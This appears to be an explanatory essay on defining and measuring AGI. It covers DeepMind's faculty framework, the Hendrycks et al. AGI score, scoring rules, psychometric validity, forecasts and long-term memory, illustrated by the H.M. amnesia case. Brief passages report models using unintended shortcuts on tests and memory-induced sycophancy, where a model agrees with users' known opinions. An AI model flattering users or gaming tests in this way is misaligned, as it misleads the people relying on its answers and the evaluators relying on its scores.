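AGI is still a meaningful idea despite the theorems, but they support a modest demand that anyone who claims a level publish the task list, the weight of each task and the budget. Morris and colleagues suggest partly avoiding the choice of distribution by searching for failures instead of sampling tasks. A critic can then show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Once determined testers find only very unusual failures, those failures hardly matter in practice.

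### From tasks to faculties

DeepMind's cognitive framework, published by Burnell and colleagues in March 2026, begins to supply the missing task list. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper divides each faculty into narrower abilities that a test could target. Memory, for example, includes recalling facts and specific events, retaining practiced skills, remembering to do something at the right moment, and discarding outdated information.

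The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on private tasks that vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the results as a profile. *A Definition of AGI* instead adds the ten parts of its AGI score into one number.

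The profile shows weaknesses that a count of tasks could hide, so there is no need to decide how many tasks make "most". Burnell and colleagues also changed the comparison group, from adults who have the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. This matters most for specialist knowledge. Few people in such a sample know much medicine, so a system could easily beat the median and still know less than most doctors. The 50th percentile is therefore a lower standard here than at Level 2, even though a shortfall in one faculty now counts against the system however well it does in the other nine. Legg and Morris worked on both papers, so overlapping teams at Google DeepMind have defined two different human levels.

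The framework does not depend on how a system works internally, so Burnell and colleagues measure how much it retains, for how long and how accurately, without requiring human-like long-term storage. They treat never taking in a new fact as a failure of learning, and taking it in but later losing it as a failure of memory.

So far the framework is mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still have to show how strongly each faculty affects performance on real work. Until they do, a low score in attention, for example, shows that a system differs from people but not which jobs it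 would fail at, so anyone deploying the system would still need to test it on the job itself.

### How the threshold moves the forecast

Legg's "minimal AGI" is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. It compares AI with ordinary people, but its rule for combining results is strict. According to The Decoder, Legg would accept that a system had reached minimal AGI only if it passed all the typical tasks and if teams of people with full access to the system then failed to find a weak point after months of searching. The second condition turns the search for failures described in the 2023 paper into a test.

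In September 2026 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

DeepMind also uses "AGI" for something more demanding. That September, the company set up an institute to publish essays on AGI, with Legg as one of its directors. The institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer to Legg's "full AGI", so a headline that DeepMind expects "AGI" by some date is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two definitions applies.

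The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, set a far stricter milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The baseline is the professionals' performance in 2025.

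This definition uses a percentile similar to the one for DeepMind's Expert AGI, but it also limits the system's price and requires it to be on sale. Morris and colleagues wanted to keep such conditions out of the definition of AGI. A system would not qualify here if it mastered every office job except one, or if it did them all at six times the cost of a person.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047. Because the dates assume that the event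 happens, the experts' overall chance of it happening by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (80 percent times 50 percent).

The two decades between Legg's date and the panel's partly reflect differences between the forecasters, not just between the definitions. Legg's own two estimates better show the effect of a higher threshold. He expects full AGI only three to six years after minimal AGI. The institute's milestone differs from full AGI, and its conditions on cost and on every occupation could add years, but the panel may also expect slower progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

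## The AGI score built from human intelligence tests

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, measured with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The group graded two AI models on these abilities, five months before DeepMind published its ten faculties.

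### Where the ten abilities come from

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Psychologists give many people a varied set of tests and calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. Suppose people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, but are only slightly better than others at picturing a rotated shape. Factor analysis would put vocabulary and factual knowledge in one group and mental rotation in another. Psychologists interpret each group, or factor, as an ability that all its tests measure.

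People who do well on one kind of cognitive test also tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain it. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Carroll's later survey of factor-analytic studies produced a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow some version of this hierarchy.

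*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 domains in the theory of human intelligence and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones when they turned it into a test for AI. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's hands or sensors. They gave the remaining ten equal weight to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

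Aguilera Briones credits the score with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a developer cannot drop a weak ability after seeing the results without openly changing the definition. But the definition leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person gives it each task.

### Grading by hand

*A Definition of AGI* is a marking guide for human graders, not an automated test. It splits each broad ability into narrower ones, assigns points to each narrower ability, and describes the tasks with examples. For some tasks, it also names an existing test and a pass mark.

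Common sense, for example, is worth 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. With web search off, the system must score above 85 percent on questions about everyday physical situations and above 80 percent on questions about ordinary moral judgments, with no partial credit. Science is worth another 2 points, which a system can earn through Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high school students for college credit. The top mark of 5 in one science earns 1 point, and 5s in two or more earn both. In writing, a score of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from a graduate school entrance exam earns all 3 points.

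Other tasks leave more to the grader. One is to count how many times a letter appears in a word. In another, the grader plays the first 18 seconds of "White Christmas" and asks which word comes next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Their own total for GPT-5 went from 58 in the Center for AI Safety's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* to 57 in the current paper.

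The "well-educated adult" is a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which a college degree does not guarantee. If 80 percent of well-educated adults could get full marks on any one ability, and the abilities were unrelated, only about 11 percent would get full marks on all ten (0.8 to the tenth power). The true share would be higher because human abilities are correlated, but many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent would still score below 100.

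This adult is also an English speaker and, for some questions, an American. The example tasks include proofreading English, naming the US president and explaining the aims of the civil rights movement. Hendrycks and colleagues list the focus on English among their limitations and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Until then, a low score for culture may partly reflect which country's culture the test covers.

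### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The published scores compare GPT-4, from 2023, with GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
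| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
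| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning and mathematics together accounted for 13 points of the 30-point improvement. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but only half marks for inferring a general rule from examples. It transcribed speech well but failed the tests of rhythm and musical judgment. Neither model earned any points for storing new memories or any of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

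Sight and hearing affect more of the total than the table suggests. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering images, sounds or links between the two. A system that handled only text would lose all 28 points. GPT-4 scored 0 of these 28 points and 27 of the other 72, while GPT-5 scored 12 of the 28 and 45 of the 72. A weakness in perception therefore lowers the scores for several abilities, even though all ten have equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another and that many of the tests combine them.

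These scores cover two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed no others in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 figures. Models have improved considerably since then. The research organization Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5. The index can't be converted into an AGI score because the two scales measure different things.

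Newer models have a partial profile. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built nine tests, modeled largely on a standard adult intelligence test but extended far beyond human limits, and gave them to models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Some memory tests used sequences of up to 1,600 items, while the human versions stop at eight or nine. Overall scores rose steeply from one generation of Gemini to the next, but the models improved much more slowly at noticing what was missing from a picture.

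### Adding up unequal abilities

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57. A plain sum gives points in mathematics and memory storage equal weight, so the 10 in mathematics makes up for the 0 in storage. Other rules for combining the same scores give very different results.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. It falls when the scores are uneven, and a single zero makes the result zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1 point for storage, its geometric mean would have been 4.9 out of 10, or 49 percent. A lowest-ability rule is stricter, because the total is the worst of the ten scores.

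| Rule | GPT-4, percent | GPT-5, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 27 | 57 |
| Sum without speed, rescaled to 100 | 27 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest ability | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out speed makes little difference to the totals, but there is good reason to do it, because a model's speed depends partly on the computers running it. Faster chips could raise its score without changing its weights. GPT-5 also takes longer in its "thinking" mode, so a developer can trade speed for better reasoning.

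Grouping the abilities differently has a larger effect. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as a single ability, GPT-5 would average 9.7 on it and score 47 percent across the resulting eight abilities. GPT-4 would score 19 percent. Equal weights are at least a deliberate choice. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though there is no reason to think law is a better sign of intelligence.

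Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the plain sum and the stricter rules. It uses a family of averages,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. The number *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates the result for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. This gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent, using the earlier 58-point profile for GPT-5.

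Fourati argues that this is more realistic because a severe weakness in memory or perception limits everything else a system does. It also shows when progress comes from making strong abilities stronger. But the measure is very sensitive to zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula working, and reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5. That mean would be about 39 percent with a floor of one hundredth and 0 with a true zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 3 points, the plain sum would increase by 3, but Fourati's combined measure would rise from 24 to about 54 percent.

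As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, about 10 or 18 percent depending on the version, are closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence because the share of puzzles a model solves and its average across ten human abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that their own total "could be misleading". For example, a system that scores 90 overall but 0 on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, a comparison that fits a stricter rule better than a sum. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

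The choice between these scoring rules affects how close GPT-5 appears to AGI, but not what would count as AGI. A system can reach 100 on the plain sum only with full marks on every ability, and then the geometric mean, the lowest score and Fourati's measure are all 100 percent too. Leaving out speed does change what would count, because a slow system could then qualify.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

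The most serious objection is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis for the ten abilities, describes how people differ from one another. Its factors come from correlations across many human test-takers, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses may not follow the same pattern. Krakauer makes the related point that "general" intelligence in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has.

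Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. They argue that researchers must first establish measurement invariance, meaning that a test works the same way in both groups. In a simple version of the theory, the score on test item *i* is

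*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the underlying ability, *α*ᵢ reflects how easy the item is, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the item depends on the ability, and *ε*ᵢ is chance. Invariance requires people and machines with the same *ξ* to have the same distribution of scores. If an item is easier for machines for a reason unrelated to the ability, or depends on a different ability in them, a person and a machine can get the same score without having the same ability.

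A vocabulary test shows how this can go wrong. Psychologists use rare words to make such tests harder for people, so knowing them is a sign of a large vocabulary. But when Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave models 184 vocabulary questions, the models did about as well on rare words as on more common ones.

A model's result on one test also predicts less about its other results than a person's would. In an earlier part of the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 99.9 percent of people on verbal comprehension but only around the 10th percentile on visual reasoning. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote 39 algebra puzzles about balanced scales in two forms, words and pictures. The mathematics was the same, but successive models improved much faster on the written version, a difference that a single label such as "quantitative reasoning" would hide.

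Krakauer applied a technique related to factor analysis to AI models instead of people. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one general factor explained 90 percent of the variation, much more than it does in people. It still explained 77 percent after Krakauer adjusted for newer models' tendency to score higher.

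That strong general factor could come from how models are developed rather than from a similarity to people. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train different models on overlapping text, and try to raise their scores on known benchmarks. The smaller factors did not match the human theory. After Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and grade-school word problems grouped with coding, whereas *A Definition of AGI* puts both kinds of mathematics under one ability. Krakauer calls the findings preliminary because the samples are small.

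Some of the evidence against human tests is less relevant to the AGI score. The worked example from Sühr and colleagues uses a personality questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes similar failures, including models that agree with both a statement about themselves and its opposite. This habit of agreeing can distort a personality score, but it doesn't help a model solve an equation. Shortcuts are a bigger concern for tests with right answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that top reasoning models such as o3 can match human accuracy while often relying on rules the test designers did not intend.

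Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the objection by testing narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one area cannot hide a weakness in another. In people, success on a few tasks predicts success on many others, but they do not assume the same of machines. A model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get credit for its verbal skill and lose points for its poor visual reasoning.

AI companies sometimes train models on questions very similar or identical to those in a test, so "A Definition of AGI" recommends that graders reword the questions or use new ones of the same kind. It treats most fixed datasets as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a particular set of questions without being able to do the task in general. Describing the task instead lets graders use the best tests available at the time, but graders in different years may then use different tests,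 which makes their scores harder to compare.

These precautions give good reason to believe that a system with a high score can do the tasks described. They don't establish that it has the same underlying abilities as a person, a question Hendrycks and colleagues say they are also investigating. A model might answer reworded questions correctly by a method that fails in situations where a person would succeed. Testing whether the abilities are the same would require results from many models, to see whether scores on the tasks within each ability correlate, and evidence that the scores predict performance on other tasks. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and *Position*, which argues for validating such tests first.

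### Separating AGI from economic value

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AGI score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate or how quickly businesses will adopt it. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology can also be very profitable, such as the iPhone, which has earned billions.

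Hendrycks and colleagues use other names for systems defined by their effects. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and makes human labor economically obsolete. "Recursive AI" can carry out all the research needed to create much more advanced AI without human help. They think strategically important systems like these could arrive before or after AGI. A company might automate much of its office work with a system that fails the music and maze tests. A system that scored 100 might also cost too much to replace anyone.

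## Remembering across sessions as a requirement

Some definitions of AGI require a system to carry information from one session to the next, and *A Definition of AGI* sets the clearest threshold. It gives 10 of its 100 points to long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience. Storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A system that forgets each day's conversations can score at most 90, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

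### Ten points for remembering yesterday

The points cover nine kinds of task.

| What the system must remember | Points | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between names, faces and voices | 2 | Name the person who is speaking | 48 hours |
| A user's preferences and corrections | 1 | Use the Oxford comma without a reminder | One week |
| A procedure | 1 | Clean a dataset by rules the user taught it | One week |
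| A story | 1 | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story | 48 hours |
| A film | 1 | Explain the characters' motives | 48 hours |
| Events and their context | 1 | Summarize earlier conversations with the user | One week |
| Exact wording | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick | 48 hours |
| A set of items | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order | 48 hours |
| A visual design | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram | 48 hours |

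Several of these require more than storing a fact. In one example, the user mentions now weighing 160 pounds instead of 155, at the same height, and a week later asks for their body mass index. The system must treat the old weight as outdated. For someone 5 feet 10 inches tall, the new weight gives the correct answer of 23.0, while the old one gives 22.2, an error the user could easily miss.

Other tasks, such as the word-list test, are hard for people. Two days after seeing the list, a system must recall at least 90 percent of the words, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be correct. For a 20-word list, that means at least 18 correct answers and no more than two wrong ones. Many well-educated adults would probably fail after seeing the list once. In daily life they would write it down, as they would the grocery list in one of the paper's own examples of a memory question, "Can you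 remind me what our grocery list is?"

### Why both models scored zero

Appendix F of the paper requires that the questions in all these tests come in a different session from the one in which the system received the information, and that external tools such as internet search be off. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the separate session is meant to test long-term storage and not working memory. In the same session, a model could reread the story in its context window.

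The zeros were predictable under these conditions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have fixed weights, the new session clears the context, and the ban on tools rules out saving the information to a file, so the system no longer holds it anywhere. Any later model with fixed weights would also score zero, even if it were much more capable, so this part of the test mainly detects how a system is built.

The conditions are less clear for the products people use. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how saved memories can harm a model's answers, reports that ChatGPT can save statements about the user during a conversation and that Claude can do so when a session ends. In the simplest arrangement it describes, the software puts every saved statement in front of the user's next request, so the model can read them without calling a tool. Appendix F does not specify whether this counts as an external tool. The zeros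 suggest that the graders switched such features off or gave them no credit.

The delays are also vague. The appendix specifies "48 hours' worth of experiences" between learning and testing, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how much text or video that is for a model, which can read a novel in seconds. The amount makes no difference to a model with fixed weights, but it would matter a great deal for one whose weights change with use, because the more it learns in the meantime, the more likely it is to overwrite what it learned about the story.

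### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. Their main example is the use of a long context window in place of memory. A programmer who wants to ask a model about a large body of code can paste all of it into the context. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expensive, and argue that so much text can overload the model's attention. They also expect it to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

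Their other example is retrieval, which they think hides two weaknesses. It makes up for a model's unreliable access to facts learned in training, and it hides the lack of a private, updatable record of the model's own experience. In their view, looking facts up in a database is no substitute for the memory needed for learning and for understanding a long relationship. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

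Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a possible solution, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to absorb new experience. One example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without altering the original ones. An adapter is a file that software loads alongside the model, so they would accept some stored files as memory, provided that the files change how the model processes text instead of giving it more text to read.

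Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, make the same case and think lasting memory will need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A model needs at least half the points for storage to reach that score. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased this confidence.

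*Continual Learning*, an essay on the same definition, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that any confident date for AGI is an illusion, because researchers can extend a trend in mathematics or vision but can't extend one from a score that has stayed at zero. The test conditions cause part of that problem, since steady improvement in notes and retrieval can't appear in the score if graders give no credit for them.

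### Four ways to carry information forward

Developers have four main ways to make a system remember. They can keep the whole history in a long context, save short notes, store the full record and search it, or change the model's weights. Many products combine several.

| Method | What survives | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Everything, word for word, until the window is full | The model rereads the history each time | It overlooks details, or the oldest text no longer fits |
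| Saved notes | Whatever seemed worth writing down | Little, if the notes stay short | The needed detail is missing or out of date |
| Retrieval store | The full record, outside the model | Storing, indexing and searching the record | The search misses the right passage or returns an old one |
| Changed weights | Facts, habits and skills, often without exact wording | Further training, perhaps for each user | New learning damages old, and errors are hard to find and delete |

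The computation needed for a long context grows quickly because the model has to process the old material again. Suppose an assistant's work adds 10,000 tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). After 250 working days, the record contains 2.5 million tokens. If the assistant rereads the whole record once a day, it will read about 314 million tokens over the year, compared with 500,000 if it rereads a fixed 2,000-token page of notes instead. Developers can save some of the model's earlier calculations to reduce the computation, but the record still has to fit in the context window.

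Notes take up little space because they leave most things out. The model or other software usually chooses what to record, and it has to do so before knowing what will matter later. If the notes record that a client dislikes long reports but not why, the assistant can't tell whether the client would also dislike a long presentation. A retrieval store keeps the reason, but the search may not find it unless the new request resembles the old conversation.

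Saved information can also do harm when it does reach the model. *PersistBench* tests for two such failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about something unrelated. For example, the model might mention a user's health problem in a cover letter. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model uses what it knows about the user's opinions to agree with them. A system that receives all its notes with every request has to be able to leave some of them out of its answer, as a person can in conversation.

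Changing the weights comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues want. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes current models as having two very large memories, the knowledge in their weights and the contents of their context window, but no way to move information from the context window into the weights. *RPMem* (2026) presents a system that tries to make this connection by storing what it learns about a user in learned parameters that carry over between sessions. Its developers compared it with LightMem, which stores memories as text, on questions that depend on a preference the user had stated earlier.

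As the history between the preference and the question grew from the shortest interval to the longest, LightMem's accuracy fell from 81.3 to 73.5 percent, while RPMem's rose from 69.8 to 74.8 percent. LightMem's stored text led by 11.5 points at the shortest interval, and RPMem's learned parameters led by only 1.3 points at the longest. The test concerns preferences, which a system can keep without exact wording, so a phone number would be a harder test for learned parameters.

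### Benchmarks over many sessions

While the AGI score treats saved text as a workaround, most other memory tests measure how well a system uses that text. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), for example, tests agents with questions about digital models of buildings. To answer correctly, an agent must combine what it reads in the building file with something from an earlier chat, such as a correction to a list of rooms.

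An older benchmark, LoCoMo, uses conversations that span 19 sessions, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). The system answers questions that combine several facts, summarizes events and produces replies that involve images. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compares later tests, including LongMemEval and BEAM. LongMemEval gives a system a history of about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and tests whether it can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about dates, notice changed information, and decline to answer when the history contains no answer. BEAM, from 2025, extends the conversations to 10 million tokens.

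The length of the history affects what these tests measure. Many current models can fit 115,000 tokens in the context window, so they can pass LongMemEval by reading the entire history, which is the contortion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Most of them cannot fit BEAM's ten million tokens, so BEAM puts more pressure on a system to select what it keeps. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds a similar gap in agent benchmarks generally. Most of these benchmarks test short tasks in small, closed settings, so systems with high scores often fail to adapt to a user or reuse what they have learned over longer periods.

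*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests the two approaches separately. Its benchmark, Memora, contains conversations that span many sessions, and some of the information in them later becomes invalid. A correct answer must use the current facts and avoid the old ones. One part of the experiment gives language models the conversations directly. The other tests six memory systems that save information during the conversations and look it up when asked a question. All six use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write their answers, so differences between them should come from the memory software. However, GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might recover from mistakes that it can't.

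Answering a question about past information is easier than acting on that information. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, in which the agent uses tools to change a simulated world, and the evaluators check the state of that world at the end. At the harder level, a value changes between sessions and the agent must act on the latest one. An assistant that correctly stated a customer's new address but shipped the parcel to the old one would fail this test. MERIT therefore resembles the preference and procedure tasks in Appendix F more closely than it resembles the phone-number task.

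### What counting notes would do to the score

If saved notes had earned full marks for storage, GPT-5's total would have risen from 57 to 67 and GPT-4's from 27 to 37. The effect is larger under stricter ways of combining the ten scores, such as the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 61 percent.

Full marks are unlikely, though. A text file could help with preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, exact wording and word lists. These are worth 6 points together, and earning all of them would bring GPT-5 to 63. The other 4 points are for faces, voices, films and designs. A harness could save pictures and recordings, but the model would still have to interpret them. GPT-5 earned none of the 2 points for auditory working memory, which includes a task of deciding whether a voice occurred in a set of recordings just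 played. If it can't recognize a voice within a session, a saved recording won't help it do so a day later.

Neither change would make GPT-5 AGI. The rule about notes affects whether a system counts as AGI only if the system has already earned the other 90 points. If such a system relied on notes, it would stay at 90 unless graders accepted them, in which case it could reach 100.

### Written reasoning is a workaround too

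GPT-5 took these tests in "Auto" mode, which automatically sets whether the model reasons at length before it answers. A model that reasons at length writes out intermediate steps and uses them to reach a conclusion it might otherwise have missed. That also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness in logic. Critics therefore find it arbitrary to count written reasoning as part of the model's ability while barring written notes.

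The reasons that Hendrycks and colleagues give do not distinguish written reasoning from saved notes. They object that contortions are inefficient and expensive, but written reasoning also takes extra time and computing. A better defense is that the model produces its reasoning unaided within one session, while notes need a harness to save and retrieve them. This difference matters for judging what the model can do alone, but less for judging whether the whole system matches a person, since the user of a product gets the model and the harness together.

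The ban also prevents the test from checking the claim behind it, that notes and retrieval break down over weeks of work. Evaluators could check this by allowing notes and retrieval on tasks that last for weeks, where failures would lower the score. Under the ban, a note-keeping system gets zero whether or not it works.

### Passing with a text file

Allowing notes makes the simplest tasks easy to game. A short program with no intelligence could save every message and return the last phone number it had seen when asked for one. It would pass the phone-number test and perhaps the limerick test. A high score on such tasks would show only that the system has storage, which computers have had for decades.

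That argument is good against those particular tasks but weaker against allowing notes. The same program would fail the body-mass question, because the request never mentions a change of weight. It would also fail to use the Oxford comma in a letter about something else. Both tasks require the system to work out which old information is relevant to a new situation. Evaluators could run a plain text search on every task as a baseline and credit the AI system only for what it does beyond that.

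According to *Continual Learning*, a system that controls its own external memory can store and retrieve experiences, but even if it does so perfectly, it may not learn from them. Continual learning also requires the system to generalize and adapt to new conditions. The essay counts external memory as real progress towards the storage ability in the AGI score. Requiring the system to improve at its work is a separate requirement with separate tests.

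### H.M.

A different objection is that lasting memory may not be necessary for general intelligence. The usual evidence is the case of Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of the medial temporal lobes on both sides of his brain to treat his severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*.

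Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that H.M. was still profoundly amnesic 14 years after his operation, despite above-average intelligence and superior performance on many perceptual tasks. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71 or 72, where the average is 100. If someone can have an above-average IQ with almost no ability to form new lasting memories, it seems wrong to refuse to call a machine in the same position intelligent.

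One reply is that the IQ test was the wrong test to use. A person can complete it in one sitting, so it hardly depends on what they will remember next week. H.M.'s score shows that someone can lose the ability to store new memories and still reason well, which is a good reason to measure the two abilities separately, as the AGI score does. But it doesn't show that reasoning alone lets someone live or work as other adults do.

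Corkin studied H.M. for decades. In *Who Was H.M.?* (2013), she describes how he relied on his family, and later on the staff at his nursing home, to remember what he had eaten, which medicines he needed and whether he needed a shower. She concludes that this help could not replace the capacities he had lost.

Other patients could not continue demanding work. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a man who was studying for a PhD when inflammation damaged the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. His verbal IQ afterwards was also 116, and his language, perception and executive functions were normal, but he had to give up the degree because of his memory. A clinical psychologist with a similar impairment after a cardiac arrest could not go back to work.

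These cases support a memory requirement in a definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult, but not in a definition of intelligence in general, since H.M. was intelligent despite his amnesia. The two positions are compatible because a score below 100 means only that a system lacks something on the definition's list.

The comparison also makes the language model look better than it is, because H.M. could still learn some things. He could learn motor and perceptual skills, as *The Nature of Amnesia* reports, and *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he formed a mental map of his house by walking from room to room. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia*, found signs that he had picked up some new facts. Corkin told PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember* that H.M. could pick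 her surname out of a list of names beginning with C but couldn't say anything about her. When a nurse later mentioned "your friend Suzanne from Boston", he answered "Corkin".

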